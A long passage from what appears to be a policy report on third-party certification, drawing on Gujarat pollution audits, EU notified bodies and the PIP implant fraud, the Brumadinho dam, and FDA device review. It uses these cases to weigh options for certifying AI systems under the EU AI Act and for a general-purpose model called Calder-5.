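The Pollution Control Board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but the High Court had created the audit scheme and had to agree to any change, which took until January 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can influence who audits a plant. Plants pay a fixed fee. When the reform began, 3ie announced that auditors' work would also be double-checked.

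As of 2019, the on-site back-checks had not started. Officials read the audit reports instead of sending engineers to repeat the measurements. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. None of the officials gave a reason, though 3ie suspects a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors.

Gujarat therefore adopted a version of the system that the experiment never tested. Plants can no longer choose their own auditors, which is an improvement. But an auditor who collects the fee and invents the readings is less likely to be caught than one in the experiment was, because even a careful reader of the report can't tell that a plausible number was never measured. Plants can also still offer auditors money.

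Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted widely on versions of the scheme but kept their existing rules, under which factories certified their own compliance in a yearly statement. They had no established audit firms or court order to build on. In Gujarat, meanwhile, factories across the state now have meters that send the regulator live readings of particulates. In Surat, half of 344 factories that already had meters joined a market in pollution permits, and J-PAL reports that their emissions fell by 20 to 30% relative to the rest. Since both halves had meters, the difference is due to the market.

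In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national Environment Audit Rules, which call for auditors to be randomly assigned to projects. The rules bar auditors from checking their own earlier work for a company. If an auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's prevails. The rules leave auditors' fees to later guidelines. An agency must monitor the auditors' performance, but its listed duties don't include repeating their measurements. In June 2026 the environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, presented the audits as a way to enforce environmental standards and combat illegal mining, according to the news report *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026).

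*The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary from Law and Other Things, warns that gaps in transparency and in the allocation of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility. One such gap concerns who chooses the auditor, because one rule requires random assignment while another includes audits assigned by a project's developer among an auditor's duties. If the guidelines let companies meet their legal obligations with developer-assigned audits, the national system could bring back the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

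## Licensing private certifiers: evidence from European conformity assessment

Gujarat's pollution auditors held valid licences but still invented readings for factories that could replace them. The European Union has long run a much larger system with the same weakness. Manufacturers of products such as pacemakers, lifts and gas boilers choose and pay their own private certifiers, and the EU relies mainly on careful licensing to keep those certifiers honest. Medical devices provide the best evidence of how well this works, because scandals in 2010 and 2012 led governments to re-examine the certifiers.

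### How a private body gets the power to certify

The European system of conformity assessment dates from the 1980s. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen argue in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that its main aim was to let goods move freely between member states, and that user safety was secondary. A private body becomes a certifier in five steps.

1. EU lawmakers set the essential requirements for a type of product, and European standards organisations write the technical details. If a product follows the official standard, authorities presume that it meets the law.
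2. A national accreditation body examines the would-be certifier. It checks the staff's qualifications, the written procedures and past files, and watches inspectors at work. A government can also do this examination itself, and for medical devices a public health authority usually does.
3. The government designates the body for particular products. A body designated for gas boilers can't certify pacemakers.
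4. The government notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which can object. (This is where the name "notified body" comes from.) The body's certificates then count throughout the EU.
5. A manufacturer signs a contract with any body on the list for its type of product, in any member state, and pays it.

The first four steps mostly test whether the body is competent and follows proper procedures, but they also address independence. Under the medical device directive that applied until 2021, a notified body couldn't help to design the devices it assessed, and its inspectors' pay couldn't depend on how many inspections they did or what they found. But the pay rule applies only to inspectors. The body itself still depends on fees from manufacturers that can take their business elsewhere, and its inspectors know this even if their salaries are fixed.

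### The missing gel

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants and sold them around the world. In 1997 it hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which approved its quality control system and renewed the approval three times. In 2004, after the EU had moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV Rheinland also certified the design. The approved design used a medical gel from an American supplier, Nusil, but PIP had been filling many implants with a cheaper gel of its own since October 2002.

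Certification under these rules depended mostly on documents and factory visits. According to the facts set out in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, announced each one in advance, and never had an implant inspected. PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel when they heard an audit was coming.

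PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer records but left its purchases of Nusil gel unchanged, according to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court that draws on the criminal investigation. The records showed that PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004, though it made about 20,000 implants that year. Auditors visited in November 2004 and checked the purchasing department. Checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in such an audit.

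TÜV Rheinland argued that the comparison would have been difficult, because an auditor would have had to pick out one gel among many materials, separate one type of implant from the rest, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. It also argued that an auditor would have had no reason to do this unless something already looked wrong, and said that PIP's implants ruptured at about the normal rate until late 2009. This argument is fair for most years, but not for 2004. Old stock might explain a fall in purchases, but it's a strained explanation for a year with none, and an auditor could have checked it by phoning Nusil.

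The fraud ended after French health inspectors visited PIP in March 2010. *Le Quotidien du Médecin*'s "Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses" reports that nearly a million implants were sold and that there were about 400,000 victims, mostly in Latin America. More than half of the 30,000 French women with PIP implants had them removed. PIP's founder was sentenced to four years in prison.

PIP deceived its certifier, and criminal courts have treated TÜV Rheinland as one of the victims. But another ruling the same day, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), describes something closer to motivated judgement. Auditors from TÜV Rheinland's French sister company found significant and recurring problems with sterilisation and complaint handling. They played down the importance of these problems, recommended keeping the certificate, and grew steadily closer to PIP over the years. Licensing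 had ensured that the auditors could recognise problems, but it did little to prevent their relationship with PIP from affecting how they judged them.

Government officials did not do much better. The French authorities also failed to stop the fraud for more than seven years, and Verbruggen and van Leeuwen note that the authorities received information about possible problems only in 2009. The evidence changed in 2010, when inspectors looked at what was in the factory.

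### Whether the certifier has to pay

PIP went bankrupt, so many victims sued TÜV Rheinland. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, claimed €40,000 in Germany, and the German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what a notified body has to do. The court answered in 2017 that a notified body had to be alert and, if evidence suggested that a device might not comply, take all the steps needed to find out. It had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records.

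The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but it left it to national law whether patients can claim damages. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen find this distinction somewhat artificial. They also point out a gap in the duty to be alert, because a body that makes only announced visits is unlikely to come across evidence of fraud and so will seldom have to take the steps that would uncover it.

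Germany's highest civil court ruled against Schmitt four months later, because nothing she had submitted showed that TÜV Rheinland knew or should have known about the fraud before her operation. French courts took longer and eventually ruled against TÜV Rheinland.

- In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable. An appeal court reversed this in 2015, and the Cour de cassation annulled the reversal in 2018, as the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) recounts.
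- In February 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) held the certifier liable in a second, larger case, the first appeal court to do so. It relied on the mismatch between gel bought and implants made.
- In May 2021 the Paris court also found against TÜV Rheinland, but only for the period from September 2006.
- In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties. It rejected the 2006 starting date, since the missing gel was already a warning sign in 2004, and sent the questions of who should be paid, and for which years, to a court in Lyon.

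*Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) cites two more rulings from 2024 under which a certifier can be liable for failing to make unannounced or otherwise justified inspections. The German and French courts applied the same EU rule. Their rulings differed probably largely because the French judges had PIP's purchasing records from a criminal investigation.

TÜV Rheinland maintains that its job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants. Its statement *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) adds that the Lyon judgments could themselves be appealed. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports that 13 victims won an average of €16,555 each. At that rate, compensating all 400,000 victims would cost €6.6 billion, though most will never claim. Liability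 on that scale should worry any certifier, but the first French judgment against TÜV Rheinland came nine years after its auditors looked at PIP's purchasing records in 2004, so they had no such ruling to consider.

### A hip replacement that didn't exist

In 2012 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Telegraph*, a British newspaper, tested notified bodies by bringing them a file, written with experts' help, for an invented hip replacement. The hip was based on a banned product that had reportedly harmed thousands of patients. According to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*, the hip received provisional approval in Slovakia and then in the Czech Republic. A representative of one notified body told reporters that the body was on the manufacturer's side, not the patients'. The body's fee also depended on whether the hip passed.

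That fee shows how little the rule about inspectors' pay could achieve. This body might have paid every inspector a flat salary, as the directive required, while itself earning a different amount for a pass than for a fail.

The investigation was a good test because its designers knew the right answer. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a real device's certificate is a false pass, because the supporting evidence is mostly secret. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* (Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim, 2012) describes a study of devices withdrawn or recalled in Britain in which only 2% of the manufacturers supplied their pre-market data when researchers asked.

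The investigation doesn't give a false-pass rate. The approvals were provisional, and a full review might have caught the problem. The reporters also looked for weak notified bodies rather than choosing them at random. Mesh Medical Device News Desk, a website that follows device scandals, quotes the investigators' wider conclusion that most notified bodies are reluctant to demand clinical data and lack the capacity to challenge it. That would help explain why an invented hip received provisional approval.

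In *Team NB position regarding the Telegraph article* (2015), Team-NB, the notified bodies' own association, defends the system but accepts that it needed better implementation. Its members agreed to make their voluntary code of conduct compulsory for all of them. The code covers organisation, competence and assessment practices. Improving these is worthwhile, but it doesn't stop a manufacturer from leaving a strict body for a lenient one.

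A few lenient bodies can do a lot of harm in a system like this. Suppose that 79 of 81 notified bodies are strict and pass 10% of unsafe devices, while the other two pass 70%. The average across all the bodies looks reassuring:

$$\frac{79 \times 10\% + 2 \times 70\%}{81} \approx 11.5\%$$

But a manufacturer with an unsafe device will look for a lenient body. If it knows which two are lenient, it has a 70% chance of passing at either one, and a 91% chance if it can try both and they judge independently. Its certificate will be as valid in Germany or Ireland as one from the strictest body in Europe. A licensing authority therefore has to worry much more about its worst licensee than about the average one.

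### The dam at Brumadinho

The clearest account of pressure on a certifier comes from Brazil, outside the EU system, though the certifier was a subsidiary of another large German firm, TÜV SÜD, which is separate from TÜV Rheinland. Brazilian rules required mine owners to obtain regular declarations that their dams were stable. In June and September 2018, the subsidiary signed such declarations for a dam holding mining waste near the town of Brumadinho. Vale, the mining company that owned the dam, paid for the work. On 25 January 2019 the dam collapsed and killed 270 people, many of them in Vale's offices and canteen below it.

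The engineers had measured the dam's stability with a standard ratio:

$$\text{factor of safety} = \frac{\text{strength of the material}}{\text{stress acting on it}}$$

A dam fails if its factor of safety, the ratio of its strength to the load on it, falls below 1. TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated a factor of 1.09 for the most worrying kind of failure at Vale's dam, in which the waste suddenly behaves like a liquid. Experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3, but the engineers used a lower minimum and signed off on the dam.

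In a May 2018 email that investigators later obtained, a TÜV SÜD engineer predicted that Vale would, as usual, put them up against the wall and ask whether they would sign if the dam didn't pass. Prosecutors say that another firm, Tractebel, had already refused to declare the dam stable and that Vale replaced that firm with TÜV SÜD. They also accuse Vale of rewarding cooperative auditors with contracts and punishing difficult ones. If they are right, the engineers had just seen Tractebel lose the work for the same refusal they were now considering.

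TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility and maintains that its declarations followed the rules in force. In 2020 prosecutors charged 16 people, five of them from TÜV SÜD, with homicide, and charged both Vale and TÜV SÜD with environmental crimes. The case later moved to the federal courts, where the judge scheduled hearings from February 2026 into 2027. Relatives of the dead and the municipality have also sued TÜV SÜD in Munich. The allegations about rewards and punishments therefore remain unproven. A stricter auditor might not have prevented the collapse, because a panel of engineers that investigated it found that the dam had shown no visible signs of distress beforehand. But a refusal to sign would have given Vale a strong reason to move the canteen.

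### Re-examining the certifiers

The EU responded to PIP and the fake hip by checking the bodies that governments had licensed. Until 2013, each government examined its own notified bodies, and a government might be reluctant to close a local business that brought in foreign clients. That year, experts from the Commission and other member states began joining the national authority's inspections. These joint assessments made it harder for one lax government to license certifiers for the whole EU.

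The number of notified bodies for medical devices then fell from 81 to 56, according to The Irish Times' *Medical devices often allowed onto market without human tests*, which attributes the drop to cross-auditing and higher standards. That is a large fall, given that all 81 had valid licences. The drop includes bodies that gave up their designation or merged as well as those that lost it, and it misses any that kept their designation for a shorter list of devices. It also doesn't show what matters most, whether the remaining 56 wrongly passed fewer devices.

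In 2013 the European Commission also recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits, at least once every three years, and compare the quantity of key raw materials with the number of finished products. The second suggestion is plainly about PIP. The recommendation created no new legal obligations. Those came with the Medical Device Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2017 and applied from May 2021. It deals with several of the weaknesses directly:

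| Weakness | What the regulation requires |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers knew when auditors were coming | An unannounced visit at least once every five years, with tests on samples of devices |
| Auditors grew close to their clients | A lead auditor normally leaves after three years with the same manufacturer |
| Manufacturers could try several bodies | No parallel applications, and manufacturers must disclose earlier withdrawals and refusals |
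| Fees could vary with the client or the result | Each body must publish its standard fees |

PIP's fraud lasted over seven years, so unannounced visits at most five years apart would have included at least one during the fraud, though it could have come late. The law also allows longer gaps than the three years the Commission had recommended, which seems an odd response to PIP.

The reform changed a good deal about what evidence the certifier must see, but the manufacturer still chooses the notified body and pays it. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this leaves out an important part of the remedy. But a manufacturer that has to disclose a refusal can't shop around as easily, and samples taken without notice are much harder to fake than a file. No experiment has tested how far these rules make up for the missing part. Prescrire, a French medical journal, expected the stronger powers to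 take several years to have an effect, and considered judges essential for holding notified bodies to account in the meantime.

The reform also caused a shortage of certifiers. Every notified body had to obtain a new designation, and only about twenty had done so when the regulation took effect. Manufacturers needed new certificates for thousands of devices already on the market. By October 2022 they had filed 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates, and a typical assessment took more than a year. Hospitals feared losing products that worked well. In 2023 the EU let many older certificates run until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk of the device. In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the rules again.

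Devices stuck in a queue are a kind of false fail, since patients go without them for reasons unrelated to safety. The extension also kept older devices on sale under certificates from the system that the EU had decided to replace. A government that raises the standard for certifiers needs to expect to lose some of them and plan how their work will get done.

The shortage of notified bodies may have the advantage of making them stricter, because a manufacturer that has waited a year for a place can't easily threaten to leave. New York's emissions garages became more lenient when they had more competitors, and notified bodies might be stricter when they have fewer. This is speculation, and regulators wouldn't choose to create a backlog for this purpose.

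### Who certifies under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, uses the same system of conformity assessment for AI that it classes as high-risk. One high-risk group covers products that already need an outside assessment, as many medical devices do, when the product is itself an AI system or uses AI as a safety component. The other covers AI for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring, exams, border control and biometric identification. The Act uses the word "provider" for the company that develops a system or puts its name on it.

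| AI system | Who judges that it complies |
|---|---|
| Part of a product that already needs an outside assessment | The notified body for that product |
| Biometric system, official standards fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometric system, standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body |
| All other listed uses | The provider |
| General-purpose model such as Calder-5 | No notified body |

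(When the police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a public authority takes the notified body's place.)

Most of the listed uses therefore rely on what the Act calls internal control, under which the provider checks its own quality system and technical documents and then declares that the system complies. A company that builds a recruitment tool on Calder-5 would assess the tool itself. The provider can also conclude that a system on the list poses no significant risk and so isn't high-risk, if it documents its reasons and the system doesn't profile people.

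When a notified body does assess a biometric system, it has better access than TÜV Rheinland used at PIP. It can examine the training and test data, and run its own tests if the provider's are unconvincing. If nothing else settles whether the system complies, it can ask for access to the model itself. The provider may not apply to two bodies at once, and bodies must tell each other about refusals. But the provider still chooses the body, as in the rest of European conformity assessment.

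None of these routes covers Calder's safety condition. The list concerns what people use a system for, and no company would declare helping a novice with a biological weapon as a use. General-purpose models have separate duties and a code of practice, neither of which involves a notified body.

The high-risk rules are also due to apply later than planned. The Act originally applied them to the listed uses from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 on new dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

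One reason was that the standards weren't ready. The Commission had asked Europe's standards organisations to deliver them by April 2025. The organisations missed that deadline, released the first draft, on quality management, for public comment only in October 2025, and then aimed to finish the main standards around the end of 2026. Once the rules apply, providers of biometric systems will need a notified body for as long as there is no official standard to follow. When the standards arrive, a provider that follows them in full can assess its own system instead.

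## Government review before sale: evidence from medical devices

A company that wants to sell a new pacemaker in Europe needs a certificate from a private certifier, called a notified body. To sell the same pacemaker in the United States, it needs permission from a public agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, attribute the difference to history. Congress gave the FDA power over devices in 1976, after a contraceptive called the Dalkon Shield injured several thousand women. European lawmakers, writing their rules in 1993, wanted to avoid slow official approvals. Both systems have since judged many of the same devices, so they offer the best available comparison between government review and private certification.

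### Two routes through the FDA

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. The least risky, such as tongue depressors, usually need no testing. Most others go through one of two routes. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) compares them.

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval (PMA) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical device | Powered wheelchair | Pacemaker |
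| What the company must show | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale | Reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective |
| Usual evidence | Laboratory bench tests and a description | A clinical trial |
| Devices from 2008 to 2017 | 28,246 | 310 |

To get 510(k) clearance, a company names a device already on the market, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and either the same technology or differences that raise no new questions about safety or effectiveness. FDA staff judge how alike the two devices are, so the company doesn't have to prove from scratch that its device is safe and effective.

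Premarket approval is much more demanding. Grennan and Town estimate that a typical trial enrols thousands of patients and costs tens of millions of dollars. The FDA also has a large say in what the trial measures, how many patients it needs and how long it lasts. This removes several choices that motivated judgement could bias, because the company can't pick a convenient test or stop at a convenient moment.

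The evidence behind an approved device can still be weak. Dubin and colleagues cite a review of approved heart devices in which only 27% of the supporting studies randomly assigned patients to treatments, and only 14% kept anyone from knowing who had received which treatment.

### How equivalence drifts

A device that the FDA has cleared as equivalent can serve as the predicate for the next one. Small differences can therefore add up over several generations, even if FDA staff judge every comparison correctly. Suppose that 4% of an original device fail, and that each new version fails 5% more often than the one before it. The second version fails 4.2% of the time, which no bench test would distinguish from 4%. After ten such steps, the failure rate is

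$$4\% \times 1.05^{10} \approx 6.5\%$$

Nobody would have cleared the tenth version as equivalent to the original, but nobody had to make that comparison.

Chains of predicates can be long in practice. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Zargar and Carr on surgical mesh, which supports weak tissue. Of the meshes cleared between 2013 and 2015, 97% traced back to six devices from before 1976, and 16% were linked to predicates that had themselves been recalled. In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, judged that substantial equivalence couldn't guarantee safety and recommended replacing the route, which nearly all new devices still use.

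The law even allows a company to use a predicate that has had the most serious kind of recall, which signals a high probability of serious harm or death. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined 510(k) devices that had such a recall between 2017 and 2021. It identified the predicates of 127 of these devices, and 44% of the 127 had relied on a predicate with the same kind of recall. Devices whose predicates had such a recall were 6.4 times as likely to have a serious recall later as matched devices whose predicates did not (95% interval 3.6 to 11.4).

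Some of that risk probably comes from the type of product, since complicated pumps tend to have more recalls than simple ones regardless of which predicates they cite. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023), a larger analysis, suggests a more modest link. It covers 35,176 devices, of which 11.4% had a serious or moderately serious recall. The probability of such a recall was 9.3 percentage points higher for devices that cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls, but fewer than 1% of devices did so. Recalls were also slightly less likely when a device's newest predicate was older, perhaps because there had been more time to discover the older product's faults.

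Devices can also drift from their original design after premarket approval, because a company can change an approved device by filing a supplement, often with little or no new clinical evidence. Dubin and colleagues cite studies in which the median number of supplements per device ranged from 6.5 to 50. One change approved through a supplement led to the recall of the Sprint Fidelis, a wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart.

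AI developers will want a similar shortcut, because repeating every trial for each minor update would waste a lot of time. If Calder argues that Calder-6 is barely more capable than Calder-5, a certifier could reasonably accept a shorter test. But the certifier should compare Calder-6 with the last model that went through a full trial, which may not be Calder-5.

### Devices approved first in Europe

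*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) is the closest to a direct comparison between government review and private certifiers. It examines safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016 for 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices approved in Europe between 2005 and 2010.

| | Approved first in the EU | Approved first in the US |
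|---|---|---|
| Devices | 232 | 77 |
| Devices with a safety alert or recall | 62 (27%) | 11 (14%) |

Hwang and colleagues then adjusted for differences such as device type and company size. At any given time after approval, devices approved first in the EU were 2.9 times as likely to have an alert or recall as those approved first in the US. The 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 6.2, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. Only 11 of the devices approved first in the US had a problem.

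The two systems differ in who decides, who pays, and what evidence the decision requires, so what looks like a clear advantage for government review may not be due only to who decides. For the riskiest devices, the FDA required proof of effectiveness, while notified bodies required only evidence of safety and basic performance. An honest notified body could therefore have approved a device that the FDA would have refused.

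The devices also differed in maturity, because lighter requirements let companies start selling in Europe at an earlier stage of development. Faults that a long American trial might have exposed could therefore come to light in European patients instead. For devices that both systems accepted, TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports a typical gap between approvals of one month if the device took the 510(k) route in the US and 36 months if it needed a new premarket approval. A company with a novel, risky device thus had much more reason to start in Europe than a company making a small improvement to an existing one. Hwang and colleagues adjusted for the American route, but no adjustment can fully correct for companies choosing where to start.

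A fair test would be to give the FDA and notified bodies the same evidence on the same devices and see which made more mistakes. Nobody seems to have run one. The journalists who submitted a fake hip replacement to notified bodies came closest, but they didn't submit it to the FDA.

Other comparisons are less independent. Grennan and Town mention reports by Boston Consulting Group that found no difference in recalls among devices sold in both regions. This comparison leaves out devices that only Europe accepted, where a difference would be most likely to appear. Kramer and colleagues note that AdvaMed, the device industry's trade association, funded a consulting firm's comparison of recalls in the two regions. The FDA replied to the Boston reports by citing 12 devices that Europe had approved and it had not. Four had caused significant harm to patients, and the agency judged that the other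 eight would have failed its effectiveness standard. But the FDA chose those 12 cases to defend its own record, so they can't show how often Europe approved devices it should have rejected.

### What the extra wait buys

Stricter review delays good devices as well as bad ones. Grennan and Town measured both effects for coronary stents, mesh tubes that hold open narrowed heart arteries. They used monthly prices and sales from 372 American and 416 European hospitals between 2004 and 2013.

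| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Stents on the market in an average month | 11 | 39 |
| Share with a published trial before entry | 86% | 20% |
| Typical number of patients in published trials | 1,313 | 280 |
| Typical total length of those trials | 28 months | 19 months |

European doctors had more stents to choose from than American doctors, and got the ones that later reached the US an average of ten months earlier, but they knew less about the stents. Grennan and Town could see the effect of this missing information because some stents on sale in Europe were going through American trials at the time. As the trials went on, European doctors used those stents more, and their use became steadier. Neither change occurred with the other stents, and Grennan and Town found practically no sign that European hospitals learned about quality just from using them.

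Their model treats each month of trials as adding a fixed amount of information. If σ is the uncertainty about a stent's quality after T extra months of testing, then

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_Q^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_{EU}^2} + \frac{T}{\sigma_A^2}$$

Here σ<sub>Q</sub> is how much new stents vary in quality, σ<sub>EU</sub> is the noise in the tests that Europe already requires, and σ<sub>A</sub> is the noise in one extra month of trials. The benefit shrinks as testing continues. On the model's scale, the first extra year cuts the uncertainty from 0.19 to 0.14, and the second cuts it to 0.12. Each extra month of testing also delays patients' access to good stents and costs the company about $1.6 million.

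Grennan and Town estimate that the best policy would have required 16 or 17 more months of trials than Europe did. They couldn't distinguish the actual American policy from this optimum. Europe also benefited from the extra testing required in the US. They estimate that if the US had dropped it, the total value of the European stent market to patients and producers would have fallen by 6.4%.

The result depends heavily on how informative the trials are. The best amount of extra testing fell to nearly zero when Grennan and Town assumed that a month of trials provided only a fifth as much information, and also when they assumed that stents varied half as much in quality. A long official review of Calder-5 would likewise be worth the delay only if the available tests can distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one.

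These estimates measure the effect of requiring evidence, not of who judges it, so a private certifier that required the same trials might have done as well as the FDA. Grennan and Town say that the two regions held stents to a similar safety standard, so their data can't show what would happen without a safety standard. Stents may also be a favourable case for requiring trials, because heart specialists read trial results closely. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman reached the opposite conclusion about drugs, arguing that a 1962 law requiring proof of effectiveness had done more harm than good.

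### What recalls can and can't show

Critics of the 510(k) route often cite Zuckerman and colleagues' *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (2011). Of the 113 highest-risk recalls between 2005 and 2009, 80 involved devices with 510(k) clearance, 21 involved devices with premarket approval, and eight involved devices the FDA had never reviewed. According to the National Center for Health Research's *Report Blames Speedy FDA Clearance for Medical Device Recalls*, an FDA spokeswoman answered that 80 recalls were few compared with all the devices the agency had cleared.

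She was right about the arithmetic. If 99% of devices take one route, most recalls will involve that route even if it is the safer one. Dubin and colleagues followed every device from the day it reached the market. They expected 510(k) devices to have a higher risk of recall, but found that the risk was lower.

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices, 2008 to 2017 | 28,246 | 310 |
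| Recalled at least once by the end of 2019 | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| With a recall of the most serious kind | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |
| Share of all recalled devices | 97% | 3% |

At any given time, devices with premarket approval were 2.7 times as likely as 510(k) devices to have a first recall, and 7.3 times as likely to have one of the most serious kind. This doesn't mean that the stricter review made them worse. A pacemaker can kill its user in ways that a wheelchair can't, and the FDA watches approved devices more closely after they go on sale, so it finds more faults. Neither study shows how many recalls the 510(k) devices would have had if the FDA had required trials for them.

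Even a demanding review leaves a lot undiscovered. Maryam Mooghali and colleagues studied 193 high-risk devices approved between 2014 and 2023. They found that most features of the devices and their supporting studies had no significant association with later recalls, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. They conclude that reviewers can't predict safety from pre-sale evidence alone and need to keep monitoring devices in use.

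The problem is more acute for medical devices that use AI, because nearly all of them take the 510(k) route and many reach the market without any clinical test. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 such devices had been recalled by November 2024, some several times. The most common cause was wrong diagnoses or measurements. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for 510(k) devices in general.

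The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, which fits the idea that better validation would have caught some of the faults. They were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early, which would be an example of commercial pressure affecting a developer's judgement. The difference could also arise because large companies tend to sell more units, and widely used devices give people more chances to notice a fault. Lee and colleagues propose clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. This would suit AI models too, because the company that benefits from the clearance would have to produce the evidence for it.

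### Deadlines

A government reviewer owns no shares in the company but can still be under pressure to finish quickly. American drug reviews took an average of 33 months in 1991. A 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted time limits. It now aims to decide 90% of applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs. By 2001 the average review took 19 months, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

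Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) studied how the time limits affected decisions, using approval times for new drugs going back to 1950. They found that approvals had begun to cluster just before the deadlines, as Harvard News Office (2008) describes. Drugs approved then were also more likely to turn out to have serious safety problems.

The FDA said it couldn't reproduce the numbers. Its own count showed somewhat more withdrawals among last-minute approvals, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Janet Woodcock, then in charge of drugs at the agency, told CTV News that the FDA wouldn't approve a drug that wasn't ready and could always refuse. Carpenter replied with a 151-page memo. He admitted missing four or five severe warnings and accused the FDA of missing many more.

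KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that 15% of 88 drugs approved close to a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later had a severe warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 others. These corrected figures replace the original 14% and 3%. They represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few disputed cases can change the percentages substantially.

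Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found the same pattern in a later study that also counted milder safety alerts. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, object that this study has clear data errors and leaves out obvious alternative explanations. One possible alternative is that difficult drugs take longer to review and also cause more trouble afterwards. They would then reach the deadline more often and have more problems later even if nobody hurried.

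The size of the effect is uncertain, and so is whether deadlines caused it. The mechanism is plausible, though, because everyone can see when an agency misses a deadline, while a false pass may take years to appear. Carpenter suggested giving the FDA steadily growing resources and more flexible time limits. For AI, lawmakers could also specify in advance what happens when time runs out. If the model goes on sale by default, the developer gains from a slow and confusing exchange of documents, but if it stays off the market, the reviewer can take its time while the developer loses sales.

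### Fees and capture

The 1992 law also required drug companies to pay fees for FDA review. Critics charged that the fees made the agency too dependent on the companies it reviewed, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). Their worry was regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Device makers have paid similar fees since 2002.

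These fees create a weaker conflict of interest than those in Gujarat or Europe. A company pays the same fee whether or not the FDA approves its device, and it can't take its application to a competing regulator if it dislikes the decision. The agency therefore doesn't lose a client when a reviewer refuses a device.

The fees put pressure on the agency as a whole. Congress renews them every five years, after the FDA and the industry have negotiated what the agency will deliver in return. Most of those promises concern speed, which is much easier to measure than how many devices the agency passes wrongly. Because the FDA depends on the agreement, it will naturally attend to what the agreement measures. The evidence from the dispute over deadlines is about the closest there is to a test of this, but it can't separate the effect of the fees from the effect of the deadlines.

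Agencies also have a reason to be too strict. A dangerous device leads to hearings in Congress, while patients who would have benefited from a delayed device rarely learn of it. Grennan and Town found no sign that this had made the FDA too cautious about stents, but that finding may not hold for other devices.

### Private reviewers without the last word

Since 1997 the US has also combined government and private review, under a program Congress created to save the FDA's time. The maker of an eligible device can take its 510(k) application to a private reviewer that the FDA has accredited. The FDA's *510(k) Third Party Review Program* describes the steps.

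1. The company chooses an accredited reviewer and pays it. It pays no fee to the FDA.
2. The reviewer applies the FDA's own criteria and can ask the company for more information.
3. The reviewer sends the FDA the whole file, its review and a recommendation.
4. The FDA makes the final decision, normally within 30 days.

About half of all 510(k) applications are eligible. Permanent implants, devices that keep a patient alive, and devices that need premarket approval are not eligible.

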